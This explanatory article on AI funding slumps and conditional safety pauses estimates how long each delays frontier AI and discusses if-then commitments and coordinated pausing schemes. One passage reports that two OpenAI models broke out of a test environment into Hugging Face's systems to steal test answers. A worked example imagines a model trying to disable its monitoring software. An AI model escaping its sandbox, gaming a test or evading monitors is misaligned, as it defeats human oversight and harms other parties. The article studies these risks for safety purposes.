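# AI funding slumps and conditional safety pauses: what makes a slowdown useful for safety

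## What funding slumps and conditional pauses are, and how each ends

A slowdown in AI development is a period in which the most capable AI models improve more slowly than they otherwise would. It can come from at least two sources, a funding slump or a conditional pause. In a funding slump, investors and lenders stop paying for the work or charge more for their money. In a conditional pause, AI developers, or governments with power over them, deliberately hold the work back because they think it has become dangerous. The two can look much alike from outside because both delay the next model. But a funding slump ends when money returns, whatever has happened to the danger, while a conditional pause should end when somebody has dealt with the danger.

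Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the effort to build their successors. Developers are the companies and state bodies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### How money turns into more capable models

An AI model learns by processing huge quantities of data and adjusting itself as it goes, which takes a great deal of calculation. Engineers call the processing power "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a small piece of arithmetic. Training compute is the total used to train one model, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a key determinant of what a large model can do. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate that training compute for machine-learning models has doubled about every six months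 since the early 2010s.

To get more compute, a developer needs specialised chips, data centres and electricity. Money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres is called capital spending. The developer uses some of the chips to train its next model, including in reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. It uses others to run experiments that help researchers find better methods, or to answer paying customers' questions. A few go to safety research. Gan points out that all these uses compete for the same hardware. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab uses half of its compute to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

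Much of the money is borrowed through complicated arrangements. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes a mix of loans, insurance policies and payments due at set milestones, in which backers and insurers can face losses if any part is missing. By August 2026, *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (Stan, 2026) argued that finance and local permission, rather than chips, were now in short supply. Even the chipmaker Nvidia had brought in the investment firms Apollo, BlackRock and KKR for a $500 billion financing effort.

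### Why some people want it to go slower

The safety case for slowing down is simple to state. Alignment, the work of making AI systems act as intended and stay responsive to human oversight, takes time. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts the argument in terms of successive generations of models: if developers don't have long enough at each stage to make sure the next stage is safe, then sooner or later they build something that nobody can control. Handing the alignment research to AI systems would help a lot, in Carlsmith's view, but those systems would need time too. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.)

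Some people inside AI companies now share this worry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary. Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They accepted that no single lab could realistically slow down while its rivals kept going, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. There were also actual training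 pauses that summer.

### A late data centre and a failed test

Suppose a developer has agreed to rent a large data centre that another firm is building on credit. Halfway through construction, interest rates rise, the lender pulls out, and the site stands unfinished for fourteen months. Then rates fall, a new lender steps in, the builders finish the data centre, and the developer starts the training run it had planned. Nobody involved asked whether the resulting model would be safe. They had no reason to, because the delay was caused by the cost of borrowing.

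That is a funding slump, a slowdown in AI development that comes from more expensive or scarcer capital, with no safety aim and no stated end. The example is invented but plausible. In October 2026, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at least 47 large US data-centre projects had stalled, collapsed or failed to win approval that year. This was partly due to trouble with power supply and permits, and partly to the burden of financing. According to the same report, Anthropic might cancel a $45 billion contract with the British firm Nscale if Nscale could not fund a site in West Virginia or deliver it on time. The number of troubled building projects does not measure how many models are delayed, because a developer that loses one site may rent another.

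Suppose a different developer has all the money it needs. Partway through an RL run, its testers find that the model, given a hard enough task, tries to switch off the software that monitors it. The developer stops the run and announces that training will resume when a new monitoring system catches at least 99% of such attempts in an outside laboratory's trials. The pause might last six weeks or two years, because its end depends on that test result rather than on a set date or how cheaply the developer can borrow.

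A conditional pause is a deliberate halt or limit on AI development that the developer or government will lift when stated safety conditions hold. The essay *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues for slowing progress rather than stopping it, but a slowdown can also be a conditional pause. For example, a cap on the size of training runs would count if relaxing it depended on safety.

The trigger is the event or finding that starts a slowdown. In these examples, the triggers are the lender's exit and the failed test. The exit condition is what must be true before paused or limited work may resume or grow. The paused developer wrote its own exit condition. The slump can end, but it has no exit condition because nobody has to show anything before the work restarts.

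### The six-month letter of 2023

The best-known call for a pause fits neither description neatly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key actor, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed it.

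The letter set a minimum length for the pause but did not make its end depend on progress on safety. It called on labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check, and it said developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable. But a lab could have waited six months, produced no protocols, resumed training and still complied with the letter's central request. The institute's own *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

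No general pause followed. That September, six months after the letter, the institute published a statement titled *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). When a pause has a fixed end date, everyone can tell when it is over, but Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the wait preparing for a bigger push afterwards.

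Later campaigns called for halts that would end only when certain conditions were met. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* contrasts its proposal with the six-month letter and asks for a pause of indeterminate length, until there is broad agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. The Future of Life Institute made a similar change in its 2025 statement, which appears in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement seeks a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

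### When lost time is a gain for safety

A slowdown helps safety only if more safety work is finished when a given capability arrives than would have been finished without the slowdown. The difference is the safety gain. It can be zero or negative, so a year's delay is not necessarily better than a month's.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses an older, related idea called differential technological development, a policy of delaying risky technologies while investing in research that makes them less dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more similar argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is in use for half as long, so researchers have half as long to learn from it. Less safety progress then accumulates by the time each level of capability arrives.

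In Gan's model, a pause can delay progress by much less than its own length. The model covers 18 months of rapid progress, during which a lab's compute doubles every six months. Suppose the lab stops capability research for the first twelve months but keeps receiving new chips, so that its compute has quadrupled by the end of the pause. If quadrupling the compute for research doubles the speed of research, which is Gan's example of a plausible rate, the lab restarts at twice the speed it would have had without the pause at month zero. The lab must do the same total research as before, so if it reaches the final milestone in month T, 2^(T/12) − 2 must equal 2^(18/12) − 1, which makes T about 23. The twelve-month pause has therefore delayed the final milestone by about five months. The lab has recovered the other seven through catch-up, which is faster than usual progress that follows a slowdown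 and wins back some or all of the lost time.

In Gan's scenario, a fixed share of compute adds the same amount of safety knowledge each month. In one version of a pause, which Gan takes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the lab uses every chip to serve customers and stops safety research along with its other research. The lab then does only 11 months of safety research, all after the restart, instead of the 18 it would have done without a pause. This pause makes matters worse, because the lab reaches the final milestone five months later but with only about three fifths as much safety knowledge. If the safety researchers had continued at their ordinary rate throughout, the lab would have reached the milestone with 23 months of safety work done, and more if they had also used the chips freed by the pause.

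These figures come from a model whose inputs are one group's judgments, and Gan says nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. But the direction of the result requires only that chips pile up during the pause and that the lab uses them to speed up afterwards. Gan's main proposal would prevent that speed-up. After a year's pause, the lab would restart capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which is enough to follow the original path exactly twelve months late, and put the spare compute into safety. A funding slump is different because the chips themselves arrive late, and money for safety research may disappear along with other funding.

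A serious objection to slowing AI development is that alignment research may depend on frontier progress, because researchers need powerful models both to study and to help with the work. If so, slowing the frontier also slows safety research, leaving little or no benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument and reply that many protections aren't technical, such as laws and agreements between rival states, which take time however good the models are. That seems right, and a pause also leaves current models available for study. But the objection counts against very long halts, in which researchers might run out of useful things to learn from existing models.

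Delay can do harm even when it makes AI safer. Carlsmith puts each person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75 percent, and the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, each further year of delay has to cut the danger from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worth it. Carlsmith expects this to be easy for some years, but perhaps not for decades. A conditional pause may therefore do more harm than good, and a slump may be useful if safety teams keep their funding while larger training runs wait.

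The two kinds of slowdown can also mix. A developer that pauses for safety may frighten its investors and be unable to afford to restart once it has met its exit condition. A government might introduce conditions during a slump, when companies lose less by holding back, and keep them in place after it ends. A developer short of chips might present an unavoidable delay as caution.

Funding slumps and conditional pauses may each have or lack the properties that make a slowdown useful rather than merely long. The size and persistence of the delay are how much later a given capability arrives, and how much of that delay remains after developers catch up. The trigger matters because a slowdown that starts for reasons unrelated to danger may come at the wrong moment. For this reason, some developers have made if-then commitments, which are advance promises to stop work unless a condition is met.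 A primer from the Carnegie Endowment puts the condition this way: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". The exit condition determines whether work restarts because the risk has fallen or for some other reason. Commitment is whatever keeps a developer or government to its pause when it would benefit from breaking it. Monitoring includes verification, in which outsiders check that a party is keeping to a limit it has accepted. The use of the time is what researchers and governments get done before the next capability arrives.

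## Estimating how much a funding slump delays frontier AI

Share prices can fall 10% in a week without stopping any training runs. How long a funding slump delays frontier AI depends on how much compute developers lose, when the loss starts to affect them, how far better algorithms make up for it, and how fast developers recover when funding returns. The last two factors have to be guessed, and the estimate depends more on those guesses than on the arithmetic. On reasonable assumptions, a two-year slump delays frontier AI by six to 18 months, though part of that delay may be temporary.

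### How a fall in share prices reaches a training run

A lower share price doesn't reduce the cash a company already has, but it makes new money more expensive, because the company has to sell a larger stake for each dollar it raises. Lenders may also become worried and charge more interest. If money becomes expensive enough, the company orders fewer chips and postpones data centres, and later has less compute than it had planned.

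Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic don't own most of the compute they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. A slump can therefore hurt them if their investors stop covering the rent or if the cloud companies stop building data centers.

How long a funding cut takes to slow AI development depends on what gets cut. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* roughly estimates that a developer can rent a modest number of chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre usually takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Some projects go faster, and xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But if lenders pull out today, most of the chips that arrive in the next few months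 will already have been ordered. Todd, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly told a reader that past investment has already "baked in" a lot of growth, so a cut might take a couple of years to show, and by then new advances might have attracted more money.

An on-time model release is weak evidence that a funding slump isn't slowing AI development. As Denain and Wu of Epoch AI describe, a model's final training run comes after a long series of experiments and trial models. A developer short of cash could skip some of those experiments and still release its next model on time, but it would then have fewer new methods to use in the model after that.

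In November 2026, after US voters backed limits on data centres, analysts at the bank UBS thought that construction pauses could put about 30 percent of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Any loss would therefore come about two years after the vote. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, growth would make up a 30 percent loss in under five months, but it might not continue at that rate in a slump.

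### Capital spending has outgrown cash flow

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet spent more than $210 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). This was 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026. Bank of America analysts expect these four companies and Oracle to spend nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026).

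In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' capital spending had grown by about 70 percent a year since 2023, while their cash from operations had grown by about 23 percent. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending. When it turns negative, a company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Epoch AI found that if both trends continued, the five companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026.

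In that quarter, free cash flow was about minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, but positive at Microsoft, at $18.6 billion, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). When Epoch AI extended each company's trend separately, Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative only in early 2027 and Meta's later that year. One quarter can mislead, though. Alphabet's included a $5.2 billion European fine and the cost of stocking up on chips that it designs and sells. Still, the rating agency S&P expects these five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

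The companies fill the gap by borrowing and selling shares. Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $173.1 billion nine months later, according to 张's *豪赌AI烧穿现金牛* (2026). Alphabet said in June that it was raising $80 billion by selling shares, according to the Associated Press' *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026). All five companies remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which it operates. But a bad month in the bond market, which had little effect on how many data centres they built when they paid for them out of income, matters more now that they also borrow.

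### Who is most exposed

The most fragile builders are the neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the chips inside. By 5 November 2026, Reuters reported, both had lost at least half their market value in a month, and the price of insuring against a CoreWeave default had reached a record. Trouble at these firms can also affect customers with plenty of money. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned in the third quarter because outside firms delivered computing capacity late. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). It is unclear whether financing caused those delays.

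Developers that depend on outside capital come next. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending has been growing about 4x a year. In November Anthropic held the largest initial public offering ever. A developer can get through a short slump if it has just raised money, but not if it was about to. Revenue also helps, because customers' payments don't depend on the stock market, at least until the slump affects the customers too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

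Rich technology companies have more room to keep spending. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities after a quarter of negative free cash flow (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Some of these companies might even gain from spending less. When AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, while Nvidia's fell (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*).

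A government that pays for AI out of its own budget doesn't have to persuade lenders that the project will make a profit. State-backed projects, in China or elsewhere, are therefore less sensitive to a fall in American shares, although public budgets have limits too. Not all Chinese developers have this protection, since MiniMax and Z.ai have both sold shares to the public and also have to satisfy investors.

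These differences matter because the leading company sets the frontier. If Anthropic were ahead and a slump stopped it for a year but left Google untouched, frontier AI would be delayed by roughly the time Google was behind, not by a full year, and Google would take the lead.

### What happened after earlier share falls

In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that made investors doubt whether AI needed so much expensive infrastructure. AI shares fell sharply, but the sell-off was short-lived, Reuters wrote in 2026. Capital spending at the biggest cloud companies grew by about 70 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

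Something similar happened in June 2026, when shares in Amazon and Alphabet each fell about 5 percent in one day as investors questioned whether AI would ever earn back its cost. The Associated Press reported that, at the time, Alphabet planned to spend up to $190 billion that year and Amazon around $200 billion. By the end of July, Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205 billion and Amazon to $220 billion. In the quarter after the fall, the four biggest spenders spent 22 percent more than in the quarter before, according to Fitzgerald's figures.

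So anyone who forecast lower spending because shares had fallen would have been wrong both times. But two cases don't show that spending never follows share prices. In the exchange with the reader, Todd argued that shares could crash without investment falling much, because the big cloud companies have fairly steady revenues, but he conceded that this had seemed more plausible before so much of the spending relied on debt.

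The sell-off of autumn 2026 is a harder test. Interest rates had risen since late summer, and Alphabet had its worst trading day ever after its October results. In early November the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4.4 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Later that month the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 10 percent in a week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, according to Croucher (2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). The companies' latest spending plans, from October, pointed to a further increase in 2027, but they predate the worst of the sell-off.

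Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, responded by forecasting that growth in capital spending would peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expected the big companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*), so his forecast implied slower growth from a very large base. Cancelled orders and the interest rates that lenders charge data-centre builders are better signs that a slump has started than share prices are.

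### What keeps growing without extra money

Existing chips remain usable when investment falls. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the stock at the end of that year was new. Suppose buyers then spent the same amount every year, and each dollar bought 30 percent more computing power than the year before, the historical rate according to Epoch AI. The stock would grow about 1.9x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third. Even if buyers cut their spending in half, it would grow about 1.4x a year for two years. This rough calculation ignores chips wearing out, but it suggests that spending would have to fall by more than half before compute stopped growing.

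A developer with money could also take a larger share of existing AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In a slump, weaker companies might give up the compute they lease and rental prices might fall, which would help any developer that could still pay.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a central estimate that better algorithms make each unit of training compute go about 3.5 times as far every year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2x to 37x. It is unclear how much of this progress would continue during a slump, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats better algorithms as important mainly because they let developers use more compute.

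Developers can also get more out of the models they already have. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6x in a year, while their raw computing capacity had grown 2.6x. So AI could keep spreading through the economy even if a slump delayed the next generation of models. A slump would do little for people who want a slowdown because of what current models can do.

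### Forecasts of progress with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues provide the most explicit published forecast of how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

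Their model has two equations:

- Y = F(A × C), where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures how far algorithms stretch each unit of compute.
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find.

The second equation implies that if experimental compute grows steadily, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times its rate of growth, so algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. Whitfill and colleagues combine this with the observation that time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so does the time horizon.

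They checked one consequence of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Each family contains models of different sizes trained by nearly the same methods, so differences within a family should come mostly from compute. Time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope for every model and test explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba had used their compute. With algorithms held fixed, ten times the compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the result as decisive, because it covers only two model families and the line flattened a little at the top.

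The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays near the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, an AI model that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the work towards them happens after growth has slowed. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are even longer, and models that can complete week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

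These delays are much longer than a funding slump should cause, because in OpenAI's projection growth slows and never recovers. They are better read as estimates of the delay if funding never returns. The model also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms, which rules out AI systems speeding up AI research without more hardware. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) says AI will probably automate a substantial part of this research once time horizons reach tens of hours. A month of human work is well over a hundred hours, so the longest delays fall in the period where the model's assumption is least safe.

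Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues included them and let their numbers keep growing, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In 2025 it argued that investors will increase AI spending in steps, looking at the returns before taking the next one, rather than bet a trillion dollars at once. Each step takes longer than the last because it needs bigger data centres and eventually new power plants and chip factories. If every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, a trillion-dollar computing cluster that would have arrived around 2030 on trend arrives around 2035.

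That slowdown was not yet visible in November 2026, when compute spending was still growing about 3x a year at OpenAI and faster at Anthropic. But these companies have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and Epoch AI expects this source of growth to run out within a few years. Estimates of a slump's effect should therefore use the growth that would have happened without the slump as their baseline, and that growth may be slower than in the last few years.

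### A worked example

The following model is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. In it, training compute for frontier models first grows 4x a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x since 2020. Funding then runs short, and for two years compute grows only 1.5x a year, roughly what the earlier calculation gives for flat or halved spending.

Without the slump, compute would have grown 4x a year, or 16x over those two years. Instead it grew 1.5x a year, or 2.25x in total. The shortfall is 16/2.25, or about 7.1x. At the normal rate, compute takes log 7.1 / log 4, or about 1.4 years, to grow that much, so this is how much growth the developers have lost.

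Now suppose that algorithms also improve 3x a year throughout. In normal times, compute and algorithms together improve 4 × 3 = 12x a year. The slump still leaves a shortfall of 7.1x, but at 12x a year, making it up takes less time, log 7.1 / log 12, or about 0.8 years. A two-year slump therefore delays frontier AI by a little over nine months.

This estimate assumes that the slump doesn't affect algorithmic progress. If that progress slows in proportion to compute, as it does in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the delay goes back up to 1.4 years. Much of the disagreement about slumps is therefore about where better algorithms come from. The lower figure is closer to the truth if they come mostly from researchers' ideas, and the higher one is closer if they come mostly from large experiments.

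The delay also depends on how fast compute would have grown without the slump. If that rate was only 2.5x a year, the same slump delays frontier AI by about half a year, assuming algorithmic progress holds steady.

How long the delay lasts depends on how fast compute grows after the slump. If compute growth jumps to 8x a year when funding returns, twice the old rate, the shortfall halves every year and is gone in about 2.8 years. The table shows how late various milestones arrive, assuming algorithms improve 3x a year throughout.

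| When the milestone would have arrived without the slump | Delay if compute growth returns to 4x a year | Delay if compute growth jumps to 8x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year after the slump begins | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 9 months | 7 months |
| 3 years | 9 months | 5 months |
| 4 years | 9 months | 2 months |
| 5 years | 9 months | none |

The delays in this table are measured from when compute growth slows, which may be a year or more after share prices fall. The same slump can give researchers eight more months to prepare for a capability that was a year away, but perhaps no extra time for one that was five years away.

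### Whether developers win back the lost time

To catch up after a slump, developers have to grow faster than normal. In the middle column of the table, they return to their earlier growth rate and stay nine months behind permanently. People who expect faster growth usually cite idle chips and stored-up ideas.

The telecoms bust of the early 2000s gives some support to the idea that idle hardware speeds up a recovery. Companies overspent on networks in the late 1990s, and a wave of bankruptcies followed. Croucher recounts that demand eventually caught up and the networks were put to use, although many of the firms that built them were gone. Similarly, a bankrupt data centre still contains working chips, and whoever buys it cheaply can rent them out cheaply. This advantage shrinks over time because newer chips are much better than old ones. A data centre that has stood idle for six months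 is a bargain, but after four years most of its remaining value may be in the building and its power connection.

During a funding slump, researchers can keep looking for improvements in small experiments even when they can't afford large ones. When funding returns, they can put several years of improvements into one large training run.

The reader who wrote to Todd objected that AI depends on investment far more than earlier technologies did, because growth in compute and algorithms relies on steep growth in spending and in the number of people entering the field. A crash would interrupt both. Researchers who take other jobs may not come back, and students may choose another subject. If chipmakers cancel a factory during the slump, building one when demand returns will take four or five years. Todd agreed that progress would slow a lot for as long as investment stayed down. The reader, in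 turn, came to think it less likely that low investment and slow progress would reinforce each other, because past investment keeps compute growing for a while.

Full catch-up at the speed in the table looks unlikely. Training compute growing 8x a year for 2.8 years would increase about 360 times, while sales of AI computing power, growing 2.5x a year, would increase only about 13 times. Developers can expand training compute faster than the industry grows for a while by renting a larger share of the world's chips and moving more of them from other work to training. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that such shifts could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another year or two even if growth in total compute slowed. This makes a short burst of rapid growth after a slump plausible, but not one lasting nearly three years. Developers might make up most of the delay after a brief slump, but probably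 much less after a long one in which factories were cancelled and staff left.

Carbon emissions provide a measured case of rebound after a financial crisis. *Rapid growth in CO2 emissions after the 2008–2009 global financial crisis* (Peters et al., 2012) reports that global emissions from fossil fuels and cement fell by 1.4 percent in 2009 and then rose by 5.9 percent in 2010, which left them about 4 percent above their 2008 level. Most of the power stations and factories behind those emissions already existed and only had to run harder. That resembles an AI slump in which existing chips sit idle, but it is little guide to recovery from a slump in which new data centres are not built.

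Catch-up can shorten the delay from a deliberate pause as well as from a slump. In Gan's example, the lab recovers seven months of a twelve-month pause, and the same can happen after other deliberate pauses unless whoever imposed the limits lifts them in stages. But a slump reduces the supply of chips, so it may cause a more lasting delay than an equally long pause that stops research while chips accumulate.

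## Choosing what starts a slowdown

A slowdown does most good when researchers can study a dangerous capability and still have time to build protections against it. Safety researchers have little to study if developers stop long before anyone has built a dangerous model, and new protections come too late if thieves have already copied one. Whether a slowdown comes at a useful time depends on what triggers it.

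A funding slump starts when investors change their minds about profits or interest rates, which have little to do with how dangerous AI models are. The DeepSeek model that frightened investors in early 2025, for example, was if anything a reason to expect dangerous models sooner, because it suggested that developers could manage with less hardware. A slump might come five years before dangerous models, a year after them, or never. People who want more time for safety work therefore can't plan on a slump, though they can use one if it comes at the right time.

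A conditional pause can be better timed than a funding slump, but only if someone can describe the danger in advance and recognise it when it appears, both of which are harder than they sound.

### What an if-then commitment contains

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its safety policy, wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on them. A complete commitment names a capability or risk, the protection it requires, and the work that stops until that protection exists. Developers have sometimes left gaps. Google DeepMind's first framework, for example, listed worrying capabilities and possible protections, but left the company to decide case by case which protections to apply to which capabilities.

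Based on the primer's main example, a full commitment might go like this:

> Suppose a person has a university education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model could give that person a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic biological weapon, we will offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such help. We will also keep its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. Until both protections work, we will not release or store the model. We will pause further development as soon as tests suggest a model is getting close to this capability.

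(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model and strip out its safety training.)

The commitment includes its last sentence because nobody can run the real test, which would mean recruiting novices, giving half of them the model, and counting how many produced a weapon. Testers can use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, or trials in which a human expert stands in for the AI and advises novices over chat. In 2024, when Karnofsky wrote the primer, the cheapest and most common substitute was a set of questions about biology or chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the work, so a model that answers badly probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but one that answers well may or may not be able to. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by acting when the cheaper tests suggest that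 the capability is near.

The buffer can turn out to be very wide. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stronger ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its model helping with such weapons was low. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that more than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough to persuade governments to act.

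The hardest problem in choosing a trigger is probably how early to set it. If a pause starts as soon as developers can no longer prove their models are safe, it may stop harmless models, and the public may take it for a false alarm. Waiting for proof of danger, however, could mean pausing too late. A sensible compromise is to require less drastic measures, such as better security, when developers can no longer prove safety, and to pause only on stronger evidence of danger. Somebody would still have to decide how strong that evidence must be.

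### Making one failed test stop several developers

An if-then commitment binds only the developer that makes it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose a scheme in which a dangerous result at one developer also stops work at the others. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model has one, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models that are already on the market and stops publishing related research.
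3. The other developers hear about the result and pause work on similar models too.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and builds protections.
5. Work resumes when the models reach an agreed safety threshold.

The third step depends heavily on what counts as a "similar" model. Alaga and Schuett mention design, size, training data and compute as possible criteria, but leave the definition open, along with how dangerous a model must be to fail. If the definition is narrow, rivals could carry on with a slightly different model, while a broad one might stop the whole industry because of one company's peculiar mistake. A survey they cite found that 93 percent of 51 experts wanted labs to pause on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but experts can easily agree on that and still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

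The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who tells other developers | What makes developers comply | Who lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Anyone, through published results | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
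| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | Agreements with the auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | Fines and investigations | The regulator |

A voluntary pause is the easiest to start, but also the easiest to ignore. A contract is more binding, but a developer could pay the penalty and carry on, and an agreement among competitors to stop work may break competition law. Alaga and Schuett think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance of usefulness and feasibility. They also consider letting each developer choose its own auditor, but then a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. A single auditor makes this harder, but the scheme then depends on one organisation's judgment.

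### The 2023 case for waiting

Alaga and Schuett published their scheme six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter called for an immediate pause. That year, other supporters of conditional pauses argued that waiting for a dangerous test result would be better than stopping at once. They said researchers would have more powerful models to study, and evidence of danger would be clearer, so governments might accept a longer pause. They also said nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing.

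A large part of the case for conditional pauses was political. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) expected conditional pausing to attract a much broader consensus than immediate pausing, because people who thought the risks were small could support it too. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay in favour of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), the companies' own if-then policies, argued that labs and governments could adopt a concrete policy but didn't know how to respond to vague calls for a pause.

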